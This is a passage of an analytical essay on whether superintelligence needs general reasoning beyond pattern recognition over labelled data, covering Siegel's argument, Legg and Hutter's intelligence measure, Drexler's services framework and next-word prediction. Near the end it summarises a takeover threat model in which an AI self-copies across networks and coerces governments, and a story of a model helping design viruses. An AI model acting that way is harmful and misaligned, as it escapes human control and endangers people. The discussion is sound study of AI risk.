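# Whether superintelligence requires general reasoning beyond pattern recognition over labelled data

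## The argument from labelled data, premise by premise

In machine learning, programs improve at a task by adjusting to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Almost everything now sold as artificial intelligence depends on it. Some researchers and company heads expect the same methods to lead, within years or decades, to superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual domains. Others think that a learning machine picks up patterns from examples people have labelled, fails when the task changes, and is therefore not on the way to superintelligence, however good it gets at its existing tasks.

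The clearest statement of this sceptical view comes from Siegel, in *AI is a Big Fat Lie* (2019). Eric Siegel is a consultant who formerly taught machine learning at Columbia University, and the essay began as an episode of a comic web series. Its target is a forecast that Siegel associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence*, and with Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In the forecast, machines reach a general competence, use it to improve that same competence, and run past human intelligence at computer speed, until a slightly wrong objective is enough to wipe out humanity. Siegel does not number the steps of the reply. Put in order, and with some gaps filled from writers who share the view, they are these:

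- P1. Superintelligence requires general reasoning, the ability to work out what to do on tasks of any kind, including kinds not met before.
- P2. Machine learning advances only where labelled examples let someone score the progress.
- P3. What a machine learns that way is pattern recognition, which is useless on new tasks.
- P4. No amount of such progress adds up to general reasoning.
- Conclusion. Machines are not heading for superintelligence, and people can drop their fear of it.

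### What a label does

P2 depends on how supervised learning works. Suppose someone collects 10,000 photographs of roads and marks each one "truck" or "no truck". The marks are labels, and the marked photographs are labelled data, meaning examples paired with the right answer. The learner is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the picture shows a truck.

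At the start the weights are random and the outputs worthless. Training repeats a single step many times over. A program runs the network on some photographs, measures how far each output lies from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. In symbols, let f(x; w) be the output for photograph x under weights w, let y be the label (1 for a truck, 0 for none), and let ℓ be a penalty that grows with the distance between them. The program computes the average penalty over n photographs,

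L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ ),

and then replaces w with w − η · ∇L(w). Here ∇L(w) records how fast the penalty rises as each weight rises, and η is a small step size. The procedure is known as gradient descent. Everything in the formula except y comes from the photographs, the network or the programmer's settings. Without the labels there is no L to reduce.

A large enough network can drive L close to zero by memorising its examples, so builders train it on one part of the photographs, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set. The test score measures generalisation, which is how well the network does on examples that weren't used to adjust it. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (2021) describes supervised learning as aiming both to fit the training data and to generalise beyond it.

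Siegel's example is a network that correctly identifies 90% of the trucks in a set of images, followed by a variation that gets 95%. In a simplified version with 1,000 held-back photographs, the old network is right on 900 and the new one on 950. They disagree on 70 photographs, of which the new network has 60 right and the old one 10. Without the labels, someone could see the 70 disagreements but couldn't tell which network to keep. With the labels, a computer can compare the two scores and choose, and it can do this thousands of times without human help. (Careful builders choose between variants on a separate held-back set and save the test set for the end, because repeated choosing on the same pictures overstates the winner's accuracy.) Changes to a network can just as easily make it worse as better, and labels allow the improvements to be kept and built on. Rothschild (2026), in *The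 New Associationism*, a philosopher's study of what deep learning implies about human learning, likewise holds that the value of labels lies in evaluation, since they show how well the system is doing and so guide its improvement.

The 95% score comes from test photographs taken from the same collection as the training photographs, so the two sets share a training distribution, meaning the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. If the collection contains daytime pictures of Californian motorways, the score is good evidence about further daytime pictures of Californian motorways and much weaker evidence about snow. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that the impressive results on famous benchmarks mostly come from test data "nearly identical in distribution to the training data". Changing the task is a bigger step than changing the scenery.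 For example, the classifier has no output that could express whether a truck's load is about to slip. In P3, a new task is one whose solution nobody could read off from similar training examples, and tasks can be new in this sense to different degrees.

### The premises in Siegel's text

Siegel and the people Siegel criticizes both accept P1. The chain of events they fear begins with a machine gaining general competence, and Siegel objects only that machines will not gain it. Siegel's usual phrase in the essay is "general common sense reasoning", which is slightly narrower than general reasoning as P1 defines it, because common sense suggests the everyday knowledge of people in particular.

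Siegel states P2 almost explicitly. Bostrom has shown audiences a line that runs from a mouse through a chimp and a village idiot to the physicist Ed Witten, with AI moving along it. Siegel replies that nobody can formally define a scale of intelligence that includes human cognition. He accepts that machine learning has scales, but "only for tasks that have labeled data", because only on those tasks can anyone compare and rank attempts. So P2 is essentially the claim that we can measure how well a classifier recognizes trucks but not how much common sense a system has. A physicists' review, *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), takes a similar view when it recommends the techniques for prediction from many labelled examples "in a narrowly-defined setting". But its list of suitable tasks is longer than Siegel's and includes modelling complex probability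 distributions and finding policies for tasks with clear rules.

Siegel's essay develops P3 the least of the four premises. It says that an image classifier will go on "getting better at identifying objects, that's all", but the general claim has to come from other authors. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* says that current methods can do only what people train them to do, "which is to recognize and repeat patterns in data". Pattern recognition in this sense means answering a new case by its similarity to cases already seen. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a fuller account of failure at new tasks in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The paper describes deep-learning systems (neural networks with many layers) as brittle, meaning that they make unpredictable errors when a situation differs from the training data. Mitchell attributes this to shortcut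 learning, in which a network finds a statistical association that gives right answers on the training set but does not learn the concept its builders had in mind. The paper says that such systems "often" cannot transfer what they have learned, which is a weaker claim than the "useless" of P3.

P4 rules out the possibility that many small advances will eventually amount to a large one. Siegel considers it obvious that improvement on one specific task does not lead to common sense, and calls the idea that intelligence might emerge along the way a ghost story. Mitchell traces this criticism, which is much older than Siegel's essay, to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to thinking that a monkey that climbs a tree has made progress towards the moon. P4 combines the claim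 that getting better at trucks never turns into general reasoning with the wider claim that getting better at trucks, translation, chess and ten thousand other things never does either. The argument needs both, and for the wider claim Siegel mainly offers the record, in which no advance up to January 2019 had given "any hint or inkling" of how a computer might acquire common sense.

P3 concerns only what machines learn in the way P2 describes, so it could be true and still have no bearing on a system that learns in another way. The second half of the conclusion needs further support, because machines that are not heading for superintelligence might still be dangerous for other reasons. Siegel addresses this by separately assuring readers that machines will stay under human control. On this account, autonomous vehicles and medical automation will kill people, but not on a catastrophic scale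 unless human attackers intend it, and engineers will take a faulty system offline and fix it.

### Other versions, and what hangs on them

Doubts of this kind about neural networks predate their commercial importance. Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that the networks' successes were mostly "confined to various forms of pattern recognition" and that there were principled reasons why they could not explain structured thinking. A recent version concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that these models carry an "anthropogenic debt" because people supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, leaving the machine only simple computations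 such as gradient descent. The models also treat every problem as one of learning patterns in language, which Roitblat thinks rules out the autonomy that general intelligence would need. This argument relies less on human labels than Siegel's does, but both hold that people do the important work.

Others accept all or part of the conclusion on different grounds. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject, as Siegel does, the idea that intelligence can be ranked along a single line. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI* opens with reasoning close to Siegel's. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He criticized the case for superintelligence, particularly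 Geoffrey Hinton's picture of copied digital brains that pool what they learn, but offered no proof based on the nature of labelled data.

The argument affects how seriously to take the possibility of a catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported that the belief that current machine-learning techniques will produce human-level intelligence or better fuels forecasts of both hyperabundance and human extinction. If P1 to P4 hold, a good deal of research, money and lawmaking guards against something that present methods cannot produce. Siegel therefore tells legislators not to regulate "AI" at all, but favours rules on biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. If one of the premises fails, the argument no longer supports a popular reason for calm, though its failure does not prove the danger.

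People who fear an AI catastrophe have often replied to the argument without disputing its premises. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) catalogues objections to taking AI risk seriously, but firmly opposes them and compares denial of the risk to denial of climate change. One objection is that there is no obvious path from current AI to general intelligence. Yampolskiy grants that this "may be true" and answers that safety methods may take even longer to develop, so any extra time is welcome. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, consider an objection closer to P4: today's systems are fairly simple mathematical objects, they improve mainly through more data, and this will not produce a machine that improves itself. They respond that a new method could change the situation at once, with no defence ready. Both replies dispute the inference that the limits of current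 methods leave us nothing to fear.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the sceptic Cal Newport (2026) responds to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport maintains that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough". He still worries about the pursuit of superintelligence, which he blames for reckless OpenAI experiments that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. He predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Newport thus reaches the first half of Siegel's conclusion but leaves out much of the second.

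### Siegel since 2023

Siegel has kept his conclusion since ChatGPT's release but has changed some of his argument for it. *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies* (2023), which Machine Learning Times reprinted from Harvard Business Review, still includes P2, the premise that evaluation against a benchmark, such as a sample of labelled data, guides the next improvement. But in the same article Siegel concedes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software capable of any intellectual task that humans can do, is a measurable goal in principle, because its developers could test it on a million tasks, from email requests to one-paragraph instructions for running a Fortune 500 company. By 2026, in *The AI Paradox*, he was calling AGI "still unmeasurable", because nobody can prove that a machine could run a large company for years without letting it try.

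*The Great AI Myth* (2024) does not mention labelled data and relies on P4, which denies that improvements in machine learning are progress along a spectrum toward AGI. Siegel now calls the opposing belief the Intelligence Spectrum Fallacy and equates it with the first-step fallacy. Siegel also attacks a more specific forecast than before, calling the promise of AGI "within mere decades" dubious and unfounded. In another column, Siegel finds it amazing that a language model can pass the bar exam, but denies that passing necessarily reveals much about the machine's wider abilities.

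The 2026 columns focus on reliability. *The AI Paradox* repeats that research is making no "concrete headway" toward AGI, though it also describes the dispute as a religious debate that is getting no closer to consensus. In *Incoherent AGI Hype Spurs An Industrywide Pivot To Hybrid AI*, Siegel argues that an error rate of 5% or even less can make a fully automatic customer-service or claims system unviable. The column proposes adding a second model that scores each output for risk and sends the riskiest to a person. Siegel still considers the hope that language models will grow into "virtual humans" a misbelief.

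The largest adjustment comes in *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, where Siegel welcomes, with reservations about the name, a proposal from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others. The proposed systems would first learn from massive data by self-supervised learning, predicting hidden parts of the data so that no person has to label it. They would then adapt to one task at a time and exceed humans at it. Siegel also endorses the proposal's claim that human intelligence is not very general, and reports reaching a similar view in 1991. That bears on P1, where general reasoning had seemed to be something people have and machines lack.

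## Superintelligence and whether it requires general reasoning

P1, the premise that superintelligence requires general reasoning, has received less scrutiny than the other three because Siegel and the people he criticises both accept it. Whether it is true depends on what "superintelligence" and "general reasoning" mean.

The usual definition of superintelligence is Nick Bostrom's. His 2014 book, as quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". His earlier essay, also called *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), made generality explicit by defining a superintelligence as "a general intelligence" far better than the best human brains at every kind of thinking that matters, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College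 lecture, explained why the definition has to mention many domains. Computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess, so without that requirement a pocket calculator would come close to qualifying.

P1 is almost automatically true on this definition. The domains of interest include scientific research, law and running a business, where people regularly meet problems that nobody has met before. A system that greatly exceeds the best of those people must also cope with unfamiliar problems in practically every field, which is general reasoning in P1's sense. An enormous table of stored answers wouldn't qualify, because it would fail the first time a physicist needed a theory that no one had yet written down. But since P1 follows from the definition, it gives no information about machines and only restates how much a system would have to be able to do.

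P1 is a stronger claim if "reasoning" means a particular inner process, such as applying rules step by step, thinking with a model of causes and effects, or whatever happens in people when they use common sense. P1 is then true only if no other process can produce the same results, and that could be false. People once had only flapping wings to study, but they eventually built aircraft with propellers and fixed wings. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, uses this example to argue that machines will think in ways unknown in biology.

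P4 denies that progress in machine learning adds up to general reasoning, and the argument is invalid unless P1 and P4 use "general reasoning" in the same sense. If the term means a range of results, P4 is a forecast about what trained systems will be able to do, and test results can count against it. If it means an inner process, P4 may be easier to defend, since a critic can point to the arithmetic inside a neural network and deny that it is reasoning. But P1 then needs separate support, which Siegel's essay doesn't supply.

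### A measure that counts only results

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the first meaning a mathematical form. They started from informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers (some 70 of them, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011)) and condensed these into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version imagines an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent acts again. The agent's intelligence is

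Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which mathematically is just a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any given history.
- μ is one environment, such as a game of chess or a coin-guessing game. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
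- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it.
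- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because E is infinite and equal weights on an infinite set can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose theirs to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

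*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula still works as a measure when E is a smaller set, so three environments are enough for an illustration. The first two come from Legg and Hutter. In "alternation", the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from the previous one. In "slide", it can rest for a small reward now or climb for a larger one a step later. The third environment is chess. The complexities and scores below are invented.

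| Environment | K | Weight 2^(−K) | Chess specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 5 | 0.03125 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The specialist scores 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.03125 × 1.0, or about 0.069. The generalist scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.3, or about 0.334, nearly five times as much. The specialist can't close the gap by improving at chess, where it already has the maximum score. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They write that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

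The formula does not depend on how an agent arrives at its actions. Legg and Hutter state that the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", which follows from how they define π. Two agents that choose the same actions with the same probabilities after every history get the same score, even if one plans ahead and the other looks up each move in a list.

One of their examples is an agent that relies on a very crude form of pattern recognition. It keeps a table of what it has observed, what it did and what reward followed. When an observation comes up again, it usually repeats the action with the best record, but one time in ten it acts at random. This agent ranks above Deep Blue because almost every environment has some regularity that it can exploit. It ranks higher still if its builder lengthens its memory and lets it look two steps ahead. At the top of the scale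 is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and every possible future. No computer could run AIXI, and its method is as unlike human thought as the table is. On this measure, an agent can become more general by degrees and in several ways.

The measure has serious limits as a guide to superintelligence. No program can compute K for every environment, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the formula as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. K also depends on which reference computer runs the shortest program, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the computer can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents if the reference computer is simple, but report no elegant solution.

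The measure also gives little weight to complex environments. Legg and Hutter note, when discussing how to approximate the sum, that short programs contribute by far the most to it. A realistic description of chess would take at least hundreds of bits, and one of a hospital or a parliament vastly more, so success in any of them would add almost nothing to Υ. A high score therefore shows breadth across simple environments, but not necessarily the better-than-human performance in medicine or politics that Bostrom's definition requires.

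### Superintelligence without a single scale

Several critics reject a single score for intelligence. Siegel, who objects to Bostrom's line from mouse to physicist, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun in a 2024 column in Machine Learning Times as saying that "intelligence is not a scalar quantity", meaning that no single number captures it. Kelly argues that if intelligence had one dimension, zoologists could rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel from least to most intelligent, but they have no measurement that does so. He adds that a squirrel can remember the positions of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is dim in other respects. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

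Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection more carefully. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but argue that no one can turn it into one number without making arbitrary choices. Suppose a committee lists every type of cognitive task, weights each type and computes that some system has a general intelligence of 3.56. Another committee with equally sensible weights would get a very different figure. In the toy case, changing the three weights to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 reverses the order, with the chess specialist scoring 0.64 and the generalist 0.52.

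Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and failures that few people would show. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such AI systems savant systems, though many autistic people find the word "savant" objectionable. Their example of strangeness is the adversarial image, a picture with changes too slight for people to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. They side with a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the data that people can't see. They therefore disagree with researchers who took such errors as proof that the classifier had learned nothing real. People fall for optical illusions too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. The two philosophers are also cautious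 about successes. They argue that a high IQ test score is weak evidence of what a machine can do elsewhere, because the correlations between test scores and other abilities in people may not hold for machines.

All this counts strongly against drawing AI progress as a line. It counts much less against superintelligence, because a system could be better than humans on every axis without any common scale to combine the axes. The mathematics is short. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a whole family of measures like Legg and Hutter's, one for each way of giving the environments weights w(μ) that are zero or more. For two agents A and B, the difference between their scores is

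Σ w(μ) · ( V(μ, A) − V(μ, B) ).

If A does better than B in every environment, every bracket is positive, so A ranks higher under any weights that are not all zero. In the toy case, a third system that scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 would beat the generalist under every such weighting. Its ranking against the chess specialist would still depend on the weights, because the specialist is better at chess. Two systems may therefore have no fixed ranking even when a third ranks above one of them under every weighting. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless goes too far, because the phrase has a clear meaning when a system does better than humans in every environment.

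The words "greatly" and "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition complicate the reply a little. "Greatly" requires some measure of distance within each domain, though not a way to convert distances in one domain into distances in another. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, and people who weight the domains differently could disagree about whether a given exception matters. For example, a psychotherapist might not count a system as a superintelligence if it beat everyone at everything except reading facial expressions, though most people probably would.

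The critics also make a claim about trade-offs, which the reply doesn't address. Kelly compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well, and points out that after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects AI systems to surpass people at many kinds of thinking, but "no one entity will do all we do better". Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise think that savant systems are much more likely than a general superintelligence. Both are forecasts about engineering, unlike the conceptual claim about scales.

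Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, support the trade-off most explicitly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), the proposal that Siegel welcomed that year. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm works best for every problem, and argue that a system with finite energy to spread over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They therefore dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. This criticism seems misplaced, since a scale can rank partial successes even if nothing reaches the top of it. The theorem also applies to brains as much as to computers, and it averages over all possible problems, most of which have no structure that anyone could learn. People work in a finite set of highly structured fields. A superintelligence would only have to beat people in those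 fields, and could do so even if a specialised machine beat it in each one.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that humans are not general, which makes superintelligence look closer. They say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is not objectively good at chess, because it is now fairly easy to write software that plays far better. In their view, evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and people overlook other tasks because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that a brain is general in the sense that a universal computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

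Both sides may be right about what they describe, but the paper's point means P1 is too strong as worded. A system could exceed the best humans in practically all human domains and still fail at most logically possible tasks, as humans do. P1 should therefore be narrowed to the claim that superintelligence requires the ability to work out what to do on the kinds of task people can tackle, including unfamiliar ones. This change doesn't undermine Siegel's argument, because P3 and P4 would also imply that machines lack this more modest ability.

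### Many narrow systems in place of one general one

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. They doubt only that one system should hold all these skills, and would rather use separate specialist systems. A large enough collection of specialists might do everything that a general system could, in which case P1 would be true of the collection even though it was false of each specialist.

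Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out this possibility under the name Comprehensive AI Services. His technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) observes that studies of superintelligence have typically assumed a mind-like agent that pursues goals, an idea first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), start instead from research and development, which produces AI systems that perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development is also a bundle of tasks, so AI systems can take over more and more of it, and each improvement helps to produce the next. The process ends with services for practically any task, including developing new services.

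Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule operating theatres around newly released equipment. A general agent would study the hospital and work out a schedule. In a scheme like Drexler's, one service could turn the request into a specification, a second could assemble or simulate data, a third could train a scheduler and a fourth could test it. The finished scheduler would only be able to schedule theatres. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler stressed that such a technology base is not itself an agent. It can produce agents, which are useful for some jobs but unnecessary for others.

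This is an alternative to a single artificial mind, but it doesn't refute P1 read as a claim about results, and Drexler doesn't present it as a refutation. He states in the slides that "automated service development is general intelligence", and that the C in CAIS plays the same role as the G in AGI. A collection of services that can build whatever a new task requires has the ability to work out what to do on new tasks. Drexler's scheme does undermine the assumption that this ability must be in one place and work as human thought does.

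The consequence for P4 is less clear. If people built ten thousand specialist systems one at a time, each from its own labelled examples, people would still have to build a system for the next task. The collection becomes general only if machines can decide what an unfamiliar request involves, what would count as success and which existing services could help. Drexler's framework does not settle whether making those decisions requires general reasoning. Someone who accepts P4 can say that it is general reasoning under another name, and that Drexler has assumed the difficult part. Someone who rejects P4 can reply that specification, data collection, training and testing are each a task on which machines may improve separately. How much AI research machines can already do is an empirical question about recent systems.

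*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), an early response by a blogger who had discussed the framework with Drexler several times over a few months, calls the ideas important but doubts many of the conclusions. One difficulty is that some jobs do not divide neatly into tasks with specifications. Running a company for five years involves repeatedly deciding what the task now is, and whoever decides needs a view of the whole job. A person could do this, but that step would then run at human speed. Another difficulty is that an owner who wants money would find it convenient to have an agent that earns it with almost no supervision, while a collection of services still needs somebody to choose which ones to use. The technology has also developed differently from a collection of separate services. A single language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, and companies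 adapt the same model to many uses.

Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks task-oriented services could be safer and easier to control than general agents, but still worries that malicious people could misuse them.

### From "not general" to "not dangerous"

Siegel's conclusion that people can drop their fear assumes that only a system with general reasoning could cause a catastrophe. Siegel makes an exception for human attackers who intend the harm, and that exception is broad. An attacker already has general reasoning and can choose the aim, make the plan and adapt when something goes wrong, so the machine has to supply only the skill the attacker lacks.

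Cyber attack fits this description well. Programs contain flaws, finding a serious one can take skilled people a long time, and hospitals, banks and power companies often run the same software. If a system found and exploited flaws faster than defenders could repair them, a small group might do damage that once needed a government agency, even if the system could do nothing else. According to P2, machine learning advances only where someone can score the progress. A program can score an attempted break-in automatically, because it either gives access or doesn't, and machines can practise against copies of real software as often as their owners like. Siegel's own account therefore gives reason to expect rapid improvement in this field. Defenders can use the same system to find flaws first, but many organisations install repairs slowly.

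Biology is the other field that people often name. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), a discussion between the economics writer Noah Smith and the author Ramez Naam, introduces its topic as the most pressing issue facing humanity. Smith argues that natural viruses and bacteria often kill as a side effect of surviving and reproducing, whereas a person with AI help could design one to kill. He also takes the wave of cyberattacks in 2026 as evidence that plenty of people would be willing to try.

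However, being able to design a disease is not enough to produce one. In his essay, Kelly criticises what he calls thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He argues that nobody can find out how living bodies work by reading and thinking, because the answers come from experiments. An attacker would also need to run biological tests, which are slow, require laboratories and materials, and give other people chances to notice. A design system would be most dangerous if used by a group that already had everything except the design, such as a state weapons programme, and would help an untrained individual much less.

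In *Here’s how we’re all going to die*, Smith (2026) imagines a miserable teenager who asks a language model with its safeguards removed to help him destroy humanity. The model does exactly what he asks and nothing more. The story makes a good case that a catastrophe needs no hostile aims in the machine, but it confuses this with the separate claim that a narrow machine would be enough. The model in the story proposes a strategy, designs the viruses and searches for a laboratory that will supply them, which are three quite different kinds of work. It needs that breadth because the teenager can do so little himself. An attacker who knows less needs a more general machine, so limiting machine generality would offer some protection against amateurs and much less against experts.

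Other threats require the machine itself to be general. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction that draws on Bostrom's book, describes an AI that acts against human wishes. It might win followers by understanding people's hopes and fears, or copy itself across the world's computer networks. It might then threaten governments with the weapons those computers control, and use what they concede to build its own industrial base. Governments, companies and armies would resist at every stage, often in ways unlike any training example. A program that could only break into computers might manage to copy itself, but it couldn't negotiate or run a factory. If machines can't handle new tasks, this kind of takeover won't happen.

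The predicted intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, is harder to classify. In principle it requires superhuman skill only in AI research, but that field may itself require much general reasoning. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on this event, and he increasingly doubts that it should.

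An AI would not have to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to take over. The system in the FAQ must be very good at persuasion, hacking, planning and engineering, and cope with surprises in all of them, but it could be worse than a child at judging a poem or recognising objects in a cluttered room. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that people who look only for humanlike patterns of thought may fail to notice a highly intelligent system that thinks in an unfamiliar way. Such an uneven system would not be a superintelligence, but its failures at easy tasks would be poor evidence that it was harmless.

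## Labelled data and what learning systems use in its place

In a 2019 essay, Siegel applied P2, the premise that machine learning advances only where labelled examples let someone score the progress, to conversation. Siegel argued that there is no labelled data for talking like a person, which would mean that machine learning can't produce a system that does so. The argument sounds reasonable because training such a system the way one trains a truck classifier would require pairing millions of conversational moments with the right response, and most moments have no single right response.

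The essay appeared in January 2019. On 14 February OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion weights that wrote coherent paragraphs on whatever topic a user chose. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text.

### Predicting the next word

Training on text works much like training on photographs, except that the text supplies the targets. The program shows the network the beginning of a document. The network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the program looks up which word actually came next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard penalty, which for one text is

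L = − Σ log p( next token | the text so far ).

Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Text so far | Next word | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| The | kettle | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The kettle | is | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| The kettle is | boiling | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is the sum of the last column, about 10.82. "Kettle" contributes more than half of it, because the word rarely follows "The" at the start of a sentence. If a training step raises the probability of "boiling" from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls to 10.13. The probabilities over the whole vocabulary must add up to 1, so those of the other continuations fall by a total of 0.25. Xiao and Zhu (2025) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that minimising this loss over a collection of texts is the same as finding the weights that make those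 texts most probable.

A network can lower the loss a little by learning which words often occur together, but to lower it further it has to learn other regularities. Suppose a text reads "The trophy wouldn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase was too". A network that has learned only which words tend to follow "too" will spread its probability over "big", "small" and many other words. If it has also learned how containers work, it can put most of the probability on "small". The Winograd Schema Challenge tests this sort of knowledge with ambiguous pronouns. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on it without training on the test's own data. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. OpenAI's explanation was that varied web text contains natural demonstrations of many tasks, such as translating and answering questions.

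OpenAI reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics only about half of its samples were reasonable. A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and could learn some tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Human evaluators had difficulty telling its news articles from ones people had written.

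Labelled data is used later in training. A model trained only to predict the next word continues text, and companies usually turn it into an assistant by training it further on example dialogues and people's judgements of its replies. But Xiao and Zhu note that the labelled data for this stage is generally small compared with the text used earlier, and they attribute the model's broad knowledge of language and the world to word prediction.

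### Whether the next word is a label

A defender of P2 can answer that the next word is a label. The mathematics supports this, since gradient descent works as it did in the truck example, with the next word as y. *A Survey on Self-supervised Pre-training for Sequential Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) says that self-supervised learning still requires labels, but that they come from the data itself and not from human annotators. OpenAI, however, called GPT-2 "unsupervised".

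Siegel's claim about conversation fails under either definition of a label. If a label is any target in a loss function, all written text is full of labels, so labelled data for talking like a person existed all along. If a label is something a person adds to data so that a machine can learn from it, GPT-2 learned language without labels.

The sceptic has a better point in saying that GPT-2 depended heavily on human judgement. People wrote its training text and also selected it, since OpenAI used only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of votes, although nobody made those judgements to train a machine. The training loss also favours imitation. Where people usually write something false, the false continuation is the better prediction, and the loss does not favour a correct proof over a typical one. A system that learned only in this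 way might have trouble going far beyond the people it learned from.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning does without an example to imitate. The learner tries something, receives a number for how well it went, and adjusts so as to get higher numbers in future. For language models, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the quantity to maximise as

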